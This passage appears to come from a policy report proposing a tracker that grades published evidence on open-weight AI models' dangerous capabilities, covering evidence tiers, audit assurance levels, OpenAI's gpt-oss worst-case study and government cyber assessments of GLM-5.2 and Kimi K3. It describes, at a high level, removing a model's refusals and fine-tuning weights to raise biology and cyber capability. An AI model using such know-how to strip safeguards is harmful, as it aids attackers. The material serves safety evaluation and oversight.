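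The tracker's tiers do not measure rigour, so a Tier 2 study can be more thorough than a Tier 3 one. For its worst-case study, OpenAI modified gpt-oss to maximise its biological capabilities, tested it before and after, and compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models it tested. The studies cover different domains, but OpenAI tried harder to find out what a determined user could extract from a model.

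Tier 3 still ranks above Tier 2 because of incentives. A company that tests its own model also decides whether to release it, and a bad result could delay the launch or attract regulators. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet deadlines. An outside tester has less to lose from a bad result and can check the developer's account. This is a good reason to prefer outside evidence in general, but it doesn't show that any particular outside study is better.

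### Why tiers should not be averaged

The tiers are ordered from 0 to 3, but the steps between them are not equal. The step from Tier 0 to Tier 1 is small because a model card without dangerous-capability results adds almost nothing to what people know about a model's dangers. The step from Tier 1 to Tier 2 is larger because it adds the first such result.

Averaging tier numbers treats the steps between tiers as equal. Suppose one developer has two models at Tier 0 and two at Tier 3, while another has two at Tier 1 and two at Tier 2. Both average 1.5. If the tracker had numbered the tiers 0, 1, 2 and 4, the first developer would lead by 2.0 to 1.5. With 0, 2, 3 and 4, the second would lead by 2.5 to 2.0. All three numberings keep the tiers in the same order, so the choice among them is arbitrary, but it changes which developer leads. The share of models at each tier doesn't depend on the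 numbering. Half of the first developer's models have an independent evaluation, and none of the second's do.

Reuel and colleagues published average scores of 0.77 for developers' own reports and 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Part of that gap comes from the way they counted. A developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out, but missing third-party evaluations received no score and so didn't lower the average. They also included only peer-reviewed third-party papers, which tend to describe their methods well.

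They also used a more suitable method, ordinal regression, which estimates the odds that a report reaches each higher score without assuming that the scores are evenly spaced. Developers' reports were again less detailed on the six topics that had third-party reports. Their odds of reaching each higher score were between about a ninth and a hundredth of the odds for third-party reports.

### One tier for each domain and version

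An average across domains also hides which evidence is missing. In the same study, Anthropic and Stability AI had nearly equal overall scores for their own reporting, 0.51 and 0.48. But Anthropic averaged 1.22 on bias and zero on environmental costs, while Stability AI averaged zero on bias and 1.5 on environmental costs.

The mistake could be more serious for a tracker of dangerous capabilities. If Osprey had a single tier for the whole model, its cyber tests would put it at Tier 3, and a reader might assume that someone had also tested it in biology. So the register needs a separate tier for each domain. The model card is the only evidence that applies to every domain, and it is enough for Tier 1 in each. If a tracker has to show one tier for a model, the lowest domain tier is safer than the highest.

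Each tier must also refer to a particular version of a model. AISI's July study is Tier 3 evidence for the version of V4 Pro that it tested, but not for the August version. The August version's entry can link to the July result but does not inherit its tier. Naik and colleagues take the same approach to agents, whose grades lapse with every new release.

They also re-assess any grade older than twelve months before using it again. This seems unnecessary for open weights, because the file stays the same. Every tier still needs the date the evidence came out and the date the tracker last searched. A tier should go down only if the tracker finds a mistake or the publisher withdraws the evidence.

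The tested version of a model sometimes differs slightly from the released version. According to OpenAI's worst-case study, its figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the gpt-oss model card, because the card's figures are for the release version. For GPT-5, however, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the final rounds of safety evaluations used the version that OpenAI released. A tracker can accept tests on a late pre-release version, or on a copy that testers modified to bring out its abilities, as long as it records this in the entry. A test on a smaller model from the same family shouldn't count, because the larger model may be much more capable.

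### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the best-developed graded scale for outside scrutiny. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit of an AI company can justify. The levels differ in how long the auditors work, how much they can see and, above all, how much they must accept without verifying.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
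|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, plus some non-public information | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Key systems in more depth, internal documents, staff from several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
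| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, but they could miss abilities that take more skill to bring out. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's own evaluations to check that it ran them as described. AAL-3 should uncover most concealment, and AAL-4 should hold up against a well-resourced company determined to cheat.

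Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 at best.

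Most published outside tests of open-weight models don't fit on this scale. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as drawing on deep access to non-public information, and a tester who only downloads the weights has none. They also limit their proposal to closed-weight models, because much of it deals with access problems that open weights often avoid. They want auditors to judge the whole company, whereas a typical outside test covers one model.

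Applying the levels anyway would give odd results. Anyone who downloads a model can examine its internals, while auditors of a closed model get that access only at AAL-3. But the same tester may know nothing about the training data, the company's internal tests or its decision to release, in which case the test would fall short of AAL-1. Some dangers that the higher levels guard against also hardly arise with open weights. For example, a company can't show auditors one model and give the public another if the auditors download the public file themselves.

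The same work can also rank high on one scale and low on the other. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. On the tracker's scale, a review without new tests would not reach Tier 3. A confidential audit could reach a high AAL and leave a model at Tier 0, because the tracker records only what the public can read. A tracker should therefore never convert tiers into AALs. If an open-weight developer commissions a formal audit, the entry can list the audit's AAL separately.

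*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades only the access that a company gives outside evaluators. It covers access to the model, information about it, and time, and links its levels to the requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Once the weights are public, access to the model no longer limits evaluators, but information and time before release can still make a large difference.

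### Whether to add a score for quality

The case for a second column on quality is that quality varies widely within Tiers 2 and 3. A developer can move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 by publishing a single score on a named test, which puts it in the same tier as OpenAI's worst-case study. If trackers become influential, some developers will probably do this.

Several existing schemes could supply criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, flags missing comparisons with human performance and results that come only from models with safeguards already in place. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records how long outside testers had access and whether the developer turned off its safety filters for them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and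 colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and finds that, of 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none.

That finding shows how much a tier alone leaves out, but a score based on the four approaches would give most models a zero and so do little to separate them. Scoring quality also takes expertise in each domain, and even experts can't judge a method that the developer hasn't described. For this reason, Reuel and colleagues assessed only what evaluators reported, not whether the work was sound.

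Scorers may also guess when evidence is missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators, and 13 of its 70 basic values are estimates. The models' ranking depends on the indicator. For example, some open-weight models score higher than all four closed ones on resistance to repeated attacks, but the pattern differs for governance scores. A single quality score would hide such differences, and readers could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

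A better solution is to keep the four tiers as the only scale and add a few factual fields that nobody adds up:

- Did the testers remove or bypass the model's safeguards?
- Did they modify the weights to bring out more capability?
- Did they compare the model with human experts or other models?
- Did they describe the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it?

The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not stated". The second question matters especially for open weights because other people can train them further. The gpt-oss study would stay at Tier 2 but get a "yes" for modified weights, while a brief outside test of the released version would get Tier 3 and a "no".

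## Model cards and developers' own evaluations

Most open-weight developers publish something that counts as a model card, but far fewer publish dangerous-capability results. Several groups have reviewed developers' reports, but their samples and questions differ, so a tracker can't copy its tiers from any of them.

### What surveys of the documentation have found

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues, contains the survey with the clearest selection rule. They used Hugging Face's download statistics from 15 October 2025. Among organisations that had released foundation models that year, they chose the ten with the most all-time downloads and took the most downloaded model from each. The resulting models were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's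 Phi-4, LG's EXAONE Deep, the academic model LLaDA-8B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. If several sizes of a model shared one report, they counted the family as a single model.

They then checked each model's technical report or model card for five kinds of safety work and graded how much the developer had written about each kind.

| Kind of safety work | No mention | One to three sentences | A paragraph | A dedicated section or paper |
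|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and variants after release | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only tampering evaluation was OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Such an evaluation tests what a model can do after someone has modified its weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. They also found none in the reports on six image and video generators.

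One in ten is not a good estimate for frontier-capable models, though, because selecting by downloads favours small models. LLaDA-8B, with 8 billion parameters, would not pass any of the capability cut-offs discussed earlier. The survey is also narrower in scope than a tracker. A developer that tested only the released version of its model for knowledge of biological weapons, and published the score, would be at Tier 2 in biology but would still get "no mention" for tampering. So the nine models without a tampering evaluation are not necessarily at Tier 1. Casper and colleagues graded the amount of text, not its substance, and did not intend the table as a scorecard.

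The most common disclosure in the survey, about training data, doesn't help a model reach Tier 2. A developer may say it filtered out hazardous material, but only a test can show whether the filtering worked for a given model. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before it trained gpt-oss. It then compared the model with its own o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose training data hadn't been reduced in this way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests. Filtering has worked better in other studies that Casper and colleagues cite, so the result seems to depend on how a developer does it.

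In a review published in May 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues looked at a larger and more recent group of 37 model families. They argue that evaluators overlook risks specific to open weights because most current practices were designed for closed models. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose, and most met none.

This suggests that the shortage of evaluations suited to open weights extends beyond the ten organisations in the earlier survey, but the two studies are not fully independent because Casper is an author of both. The review also can't be converted into tiers, for much the same reason as the survey. A family could presumably fail all four approaches even if its developer had published conventional dangerous-capability results.

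### What the Future of Life Institute has recorded

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations is closer to the tracker's question, since it records which domains each company tested and how. Three of the models it covers have open weights.

| Domain | Llama 4 (Meta) | R1 (DeepSeek) | GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tests claimed, no method or scope given | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
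| Cyber | Topics and general approach given | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Automated AI research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scheming and misalignment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The indicator also lists "not mentioned" in every domain for Alibaba, but that entry is for Qwen3-Max, a closed model. A tracker that copied the entry would attribute the gap in Qwen3-Max's documentation to Alibaba's open models, which have their own reports.

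On this evidence, R1 and GLM-4.6 are at Tier 1 in every domain unless an outsider has tested them. Llama 4 is also at Tier 1 in biology. Meta writes that it ran expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks, but it doesn't describe the tests or their results.

Llama 4's cyber tier is harder to decide. Meta lists what it looked at, including automated attacks and the discovery and exploitation of security flaws, and says it built challenges for this purpose, but the Institute's summary includes no scores. A coder would have to check the card for a specific finding, such as the number of challenges solved, and assign Tier 1 if there isn't one.

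An open-weight developer could reach Tier 2 by publishing results like those in xAI's card for Grok 4, a closed model. xAI named four public benchmarks for biology and chemistry and gave numerical results, on what the Institute records as a single page.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025), a review for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found similar gaps in reports on earlier open models. Meta claimed to have tested Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but wrote only that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. Alibaba had published basic results for Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

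The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies rather than individual models. In Risk Assessment, the section relevant to evaluations, it gives an F to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all of which have published open weights. Meta got a D+, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+.

These grades are consistent with the rest of the evidence, but an F does not mean Tier 0 or Tier 1. The section combines six indicators. Three cover the developer's own work: its dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether it ran trials with human participants. The other three are outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Expert reviewers weighted these as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. A company could publish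 a good biology result and still get a low grade for lacking the rest. The section also covers each company's flagship model, which may be closed even if the company publishes other models' weights.

All of these surveys miss the newest releases, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Casper and colleagues chose their models in October 2025, Paskov and colleagues covered releases up to April 2026, and the evidence for the Summer 2026 index ends on 3 June. Z.ai's practice may have improved since then. It says it evaluated GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but that statement is not an evaluation result, so a coder has to check the model's documentation.

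### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The fullest example of Tier 2 is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025. It covers gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) classes both as non-frontier. But gpt-oss-120b was frontier-capable at release under the twelve-month rule, because it scores nearly eleven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model of a year earlier.

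Developers had rarely published evaluations of what their models could do if someone trained them further for harmful purposes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, remarks that neither Meta nor DeepSeek visibly considers this question when releasing a model.

OpenAI's researchers studied how capable gpt-oss was in biology and cybersecurity compared with existing models, and how much more capable a determined attacker could make it. They left out self-improvement (a model's ability to advance AI research), which OpenAI's safety framework also tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that modest further training would not change this.

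They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they modified the weights so that the model stopped refusing requests, and trained it further to make it more capable in each domain. They then compared the result with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Their main closed comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, which represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

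The main biology results came from four tests: Tacit Knowledge, which covered unwritten laboratory know-how; ProtocolQA, which covered mistakes in written laboratory procedures; Gryphon Free Response, which required long answers to questions about biological threats; and TroubleshootingBench, a new test covering practical laboratory problems.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open models |
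|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On four other tests from SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than R1 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

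For cybersecurity, the researchers used problems from hacking competitions and five small simulated networks. They had no human results to compare with, though they expected that a security professional could complete all the networks and most of the competition problems. The modified model again did worse than o3.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level in OpenAI's framework even after the extra training. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level. It also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with other open models. The researchers write that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, but that the study was not itself a final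 judgement of the risk.

The conclusion about added risk is stronger than the raw comparison suggests. The researchers trained gpt-oss to do as well as possible on these subjects but tested the other open models without such training. An attacker could improve those models too, so gpt-oss's real advantage over them was probably smaller than the measured one. For the same reason, the scores for R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are weak evidence of how dangerous a modified version of any of them could be, and a tracker shouldn't treat those scores as tampering evaluations.

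The conclusion about the High level is less well supported, partly because it depends heavily on the comparison with o3. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it may have underestimated gpt-oss as well. Several of the tests also measure dangerous abilities only indirectly. A model that can find mistakes in a harmless procedure might be useful to someone making a weapon, but the score doesn't show how useful.

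Both conclusions are somewhat weaker now, because an attacker today might get more out of the same weights. But anyone looking for a capable open model now has much better ones to choose from.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, as any developer does when it tests its own model. Outside reviewers partly offset this, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of the seventeen recommendations that METR (2025) made about the method. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI released gpt-oss without tamper-resistant safeguards. This matters less because OpenAI based its decision to release the model on tests of a version whose safeguards it had already removed.

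### What makes a developer's result informative

The gpt-oss study shows how safeguards can distort a test. The released version scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, but after modification it scored higher than human experts. If OpenAI had published only the first score, readers could have concluded that the model contained no information useful to an attacker.

The distortion is harder to notice when a model refuses only some of the questions. Suppose a card reports a score of 35% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the model refused 40% of the questions. It then answered 35 / 60, or about 58%, of the remaining questions correctly. If the refused questions were about as hard as the others, a version that never refused would also score about 58%. A tracker therefore needs the refusal rate to interpret the score. If refusals explain nearly all of a low score,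 as they did for gpt-oss, the coder should treat the evaluation as a refusal test, which is not enough for Tier 2.

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. The first test measures what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second measures whether they work. A model may look safe only because it isn't very capable, so the same safeguards might not hold for a stronger successor. If it looks safe because it refuses dangerous requests, nobody knows how much harm would follow if someone got past the refusals.

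They illustrated this with four closed models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
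| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

With limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o was the only model that exceeded both. Bowen and colleagues judged that o1 appeared safe on OpenAI's own servers, despite its knowledge, as long as nobody obtained the weights. (They chose the limits arbitrarily, to show how the method works.)

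If all four models had open weights, their refusals would not be dependable, and o1 would belong in the same group as GPT-4o, except for casual users who run the models unmodified. For an open-weight model, a tracker should therefore give priority to the result without safeguards.

An attacker might also do more than remove refusals. OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss and trained it to be more capable in each domain, and both changes contributed to the gains in biology. It also had the model answer some multiple-choice questions several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores. Negative results like this are worth publishing because they show that the developer tried to get a higher score and didn't.

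Such tests are still hard to do well. Casper and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for tampering evaluations, that results can change with the details of the modification, and that safeguards which withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another. A developer could therefore choose a form of tampering that its model resists. A "yes" in the tracker's field for modified weights means only that the developer attempted such a test, so the tracker should also record, in general terms, whether the aim was to remove refusals, increase capability, or both.

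#### Baselines and thresholds

A score means little without something to compare it with. For instance, a model that answers 40% of the questions on SecureBio's virology test correctly would be well ahead of the expert virologists who took it, even though 40% may sound mediocre. This is partly why the gpt-oss results are easier to interpret in biology than in cyber. The modified model beat experts on some biology tests and fell short of them on debugging laboratory procedures. For the cyber tests, the only comparisons are with o3 and with the researchers' expectation of what a professional could do.

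Comparisons with other models help to judge marginal risk, but they go out of date faster than human baselines. A model card that has both is much more useful than a card with only one.

A threshold shows what the developer would have considered too dangerous. Ideally the developer sets it before the test, so that it can't decide afterwards that whatever score the model got was acceptable. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies disclose, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds dangerous-capability thresholds they set in advance. They also want companies to consider publishing the raw scores. For open-weight models, the scores seem more important than this proposal suggests, because readers who want a lower threshold for such models can apply their own only if they know the scores.

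Meta's statement about Llama 3.1 sets no threshold for "meaningful" uplift. Nobody outside the company can tell what Meta would have counted as meaningful, so no evidence could show the statement to be wrong. OpenAI's definition of High has no numerical threshold either, but it specifies help to novices trying to create known threats, and OpenAI published the scores behind its judgement.

#### Enough detail to check

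*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most developed guide to reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of reporting that its authors consider exemplary. They wrote it because developers' reports often leave out what outsiders need to judge the quality of an evaluation. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) grades three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 against STREAM. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so any gaps don't show that they ignored it.

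STREAM would suit a tracker's Tier 2 entries in biology. The coder can go through its criteria and record the most serious omissions in the entry. A count such as "19 of 28" would be less useful, because a missing description of the test matters far more than some other gaps, and the count would become the kind of quality score a tracker should avoid. The current version does not cover cyber, so coders in that area have to ask the simpler question of whether someone else could repeat the test.

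A well-reported evaluation can still be a poor one. For example, a developer could describe in full how it ran an easy test on a model that refused half the questions. Readers could see the problem from that description, but not from a bare claim that the model is safe.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI described its modifications to gpt-oss only at a high level and did not release the modified weights, because the details and the weights could both help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't fully repeat the study. They can check the scores by running the public tests on the released model, but they have to take OpenAI's word for how hard it tried to make the model dangerous. A tracker should not ask developers to publish these details, since confidential review by outsiders is a better way to check them.

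### When a developer reports nothing

Developers can fairly object that someone may have run a test even if the report doesn't mention it. Casper and colleagues say the same about their own table, where "no mention" does not imply that a developer did nothing. They offer three possible explanations for the empty cells: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without documenting it, or the techniques don't yet work well enough to use. The last explanation applies more to safeguards than to evaluations, since an imperfect test can still be informative.

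Some evidence suggests that developers do evaluation work they don't document publicly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* says that several developers share many details of their evaluations with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. The Future of Life Institute warns its reviewers against judging Chinese companies by US and European expectations, since voluntary public documentation has a larger role in those places. A Chinese developer may focus on what its own regulators require. More generally, the Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

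The more often developers publish the tests they run, the more strongly a report without results suggests that the model wasn't tested. Suppose developers test 40 of every 100 open-weight models for dangerous capabilities. If they publish results for half of those, 80 reports will have no results, and 20 of those 80 (25%) will be for tested models. If they publish results for 90%, 64 reports will have no results, and only four of those (6%) will be for tested models. In both cases, a model whose report has no results is less likely than average to have been tested. Nobody outside the companies knows the real rates.

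Unpublished results are probably more alarming, on average, than published ones, because developers have more reason to publish reassuring findings. The published gpt-oss results were reassuring. A very bad result might stop a release, but a developer could withhold a moderately bad one and still release the weights. So even if many developers ran tests without publishing the results, a tracker can't assume that those results match the published ones.

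A Tier 1 entry in the register should therefore read "no published result found", never "not tested", although how to code a missing result also depends on how thoroughly the tracker has searched. The possibility of a private test doesn't justify raising the tier, because hospitals, software companies and other defenders who need to prepare for a model's release can't use a result they haven't seen, and nobody can check how good the test was.

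The tracker can, however, write to the developer and ask for test results. The Future of Life Institute sent its nine companies a survey in April 2026. Five replied, including Meta and Z.ai, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. If a developer replies with a result and a description of the test, and agrees to make both public, the model moves to Tier 2 on the day they are published.

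## Independent evaluations and what makes them independent

Independent evaluations can fill gaps in the register when a developer doesn't publish results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without any cyber benchmark results. A month later, the US government's CAISI published its own in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai's documents alone would have left the model at Tier 1 in cyber, but CAISI's results put it at Tier 3.

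A government institute, a charity, a rival company and a contractor hired by the developer all count as outside testers, but they have different reasons to find a model dangerous or safe. A tracker can't measure a tester's independence directly, but it can record facts that affect it.

### Six facts to record

| Question | What the coder records | Role in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests? | The body's name and its ties to the developer | Tier 3 requires a body outside the developer |
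| Who could block publication? | Any right of the developer to approve or edit the report | Tier 3 requires results in the tester's own words |
| Who paid? | The developer, the tester, a government or another funder | Note only |
| Who chose the testers? | The developer, the testers themselves or a government | Note only |
| What access did they have? | A hosted model, the weights, or inside information as well | Note only |
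| When did they test? | Before or after the public could download the weights | Note only |

A tester that depends on a developer's money has a reason to keep the developer happy. A developer that picks its own tester can pick a lenient one, even when somebody else pays. What testers can find out also depends on the access they have. A bad result can delay or change the release if it comes before the weights are out, but afterwards it can only help people prepare.

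A right to block publication is especially harmful because readers can't see its effects. Suppose outsiders run 20 evaluations under contracts that let developers block the results, and six (30%) produce alarming findings. If the developers block four of those six, readers see 16 evaluations, of which two (12.5%) are alarming. Readers would then underestimate the share of alarming findings even if every published report were accurate.

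Some agreements are less restrictive. METR reviewed the method of OpenAI's gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions but did remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Readers know about the removal only because METR disclosed it. A tracker should note such an arrangement without rejecting the report, since a developer may have good reasons to check a text for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

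Only the first two facts should decide the tier. If Tier 3 also required proof of who paid and who chose the testers, a model could lose the tier because a report didn't say who funded the tests, even if the tests were sound. A paid contractor's work therefore earns Tier 3 if the contractor publishes its own results, and the entry should say "paid by the developer". Readers who want a stricter standard can leave those entries out.

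### Testing without the developer's consent

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. Z.ai therefore couldn't refuse access, read the test questions or change the model during testing, as a developer can when outsiders test a closed model on its servers. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same file and test it themselves. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar test by Irregular, a security research company that also ran the model itself.

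Speed is another advantage. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days after the release and published it nine days later.

Outside evaluators can also run a model badly, so CAISI took precautions. It used the compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seems to serve to customers, along with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's own general benchmark results to check that its setup hadn't weakened the model. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A developer's documentation therefore still affects the quality of outside tests, even though the developer has no say in whether they happen.

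CAISI's main cyber test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives the fix and a vulnerable copy of the software, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI scores the model by the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker wants.

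| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking-competition problems | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on its narrow tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that CAISI had written.

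These cyber scores are still a lower bound because CAISI did not remove the refusals Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2 or train the model further for hacking. The refusals probably made little difference, since CAISI found none in the ten ExploitBench tasks it checked, but further training might have raised the scores.

Open testing also costs money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that renting eight suitable chips to run GLM-5.3 costs about $30 an hour. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost about $8,400. AISI allows that many tokens for one attempt at "The Last Ones", its simulated corporate network, so ten attempts could cost up to $84,000. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because the chips can handle several attempts at once and a model reads text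 faster than it writes it. Even so, a university group would have to budget for such a test.

### Why comparisons with closed models still need cooperation

Testers can measure an open-weight model without permission, but they may not be able to measure the closed models they want to compare it with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, ran into this problem when it tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

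SaferAI nevertheless put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 must depend on partial results from that benchmark or on other evidence, and a coder should find out which before copying the claim.

Counting refusals as failures would have made the comparison less accurate. Suppose a closed model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of the tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It would score 30%. An open model that can solve 40 and refuses none would score 40% and wrongly appear more capable.

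Government institutes can sometimes avoid the problem. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, they ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off. The public gets these models with the filters on, so the testers presumably needed the developers' cooperation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives most of the results below. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the leading US models' average on ExploitBench and the finding that GLM-5.2 produced no complete exploits.

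| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it wanted | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

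Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leading US models. Its single complete attack drew attention because only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed one before. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide. If the rate were 10%, someone who could make ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, whereas "The Last Ones" has no penalty for setting off alarms.

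Switching off the US models' safeguards was the right choice for comparing capabilities, but the results don't show which model would be most useful to an attacker. The public versions of the US models would block some of the same work, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in these tests. In practice, Kimi K3's disadvantage would be smaller than the table suggests.

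### Testing before the weights come out

AISI and CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. This gave defenders at least a few days' warning. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

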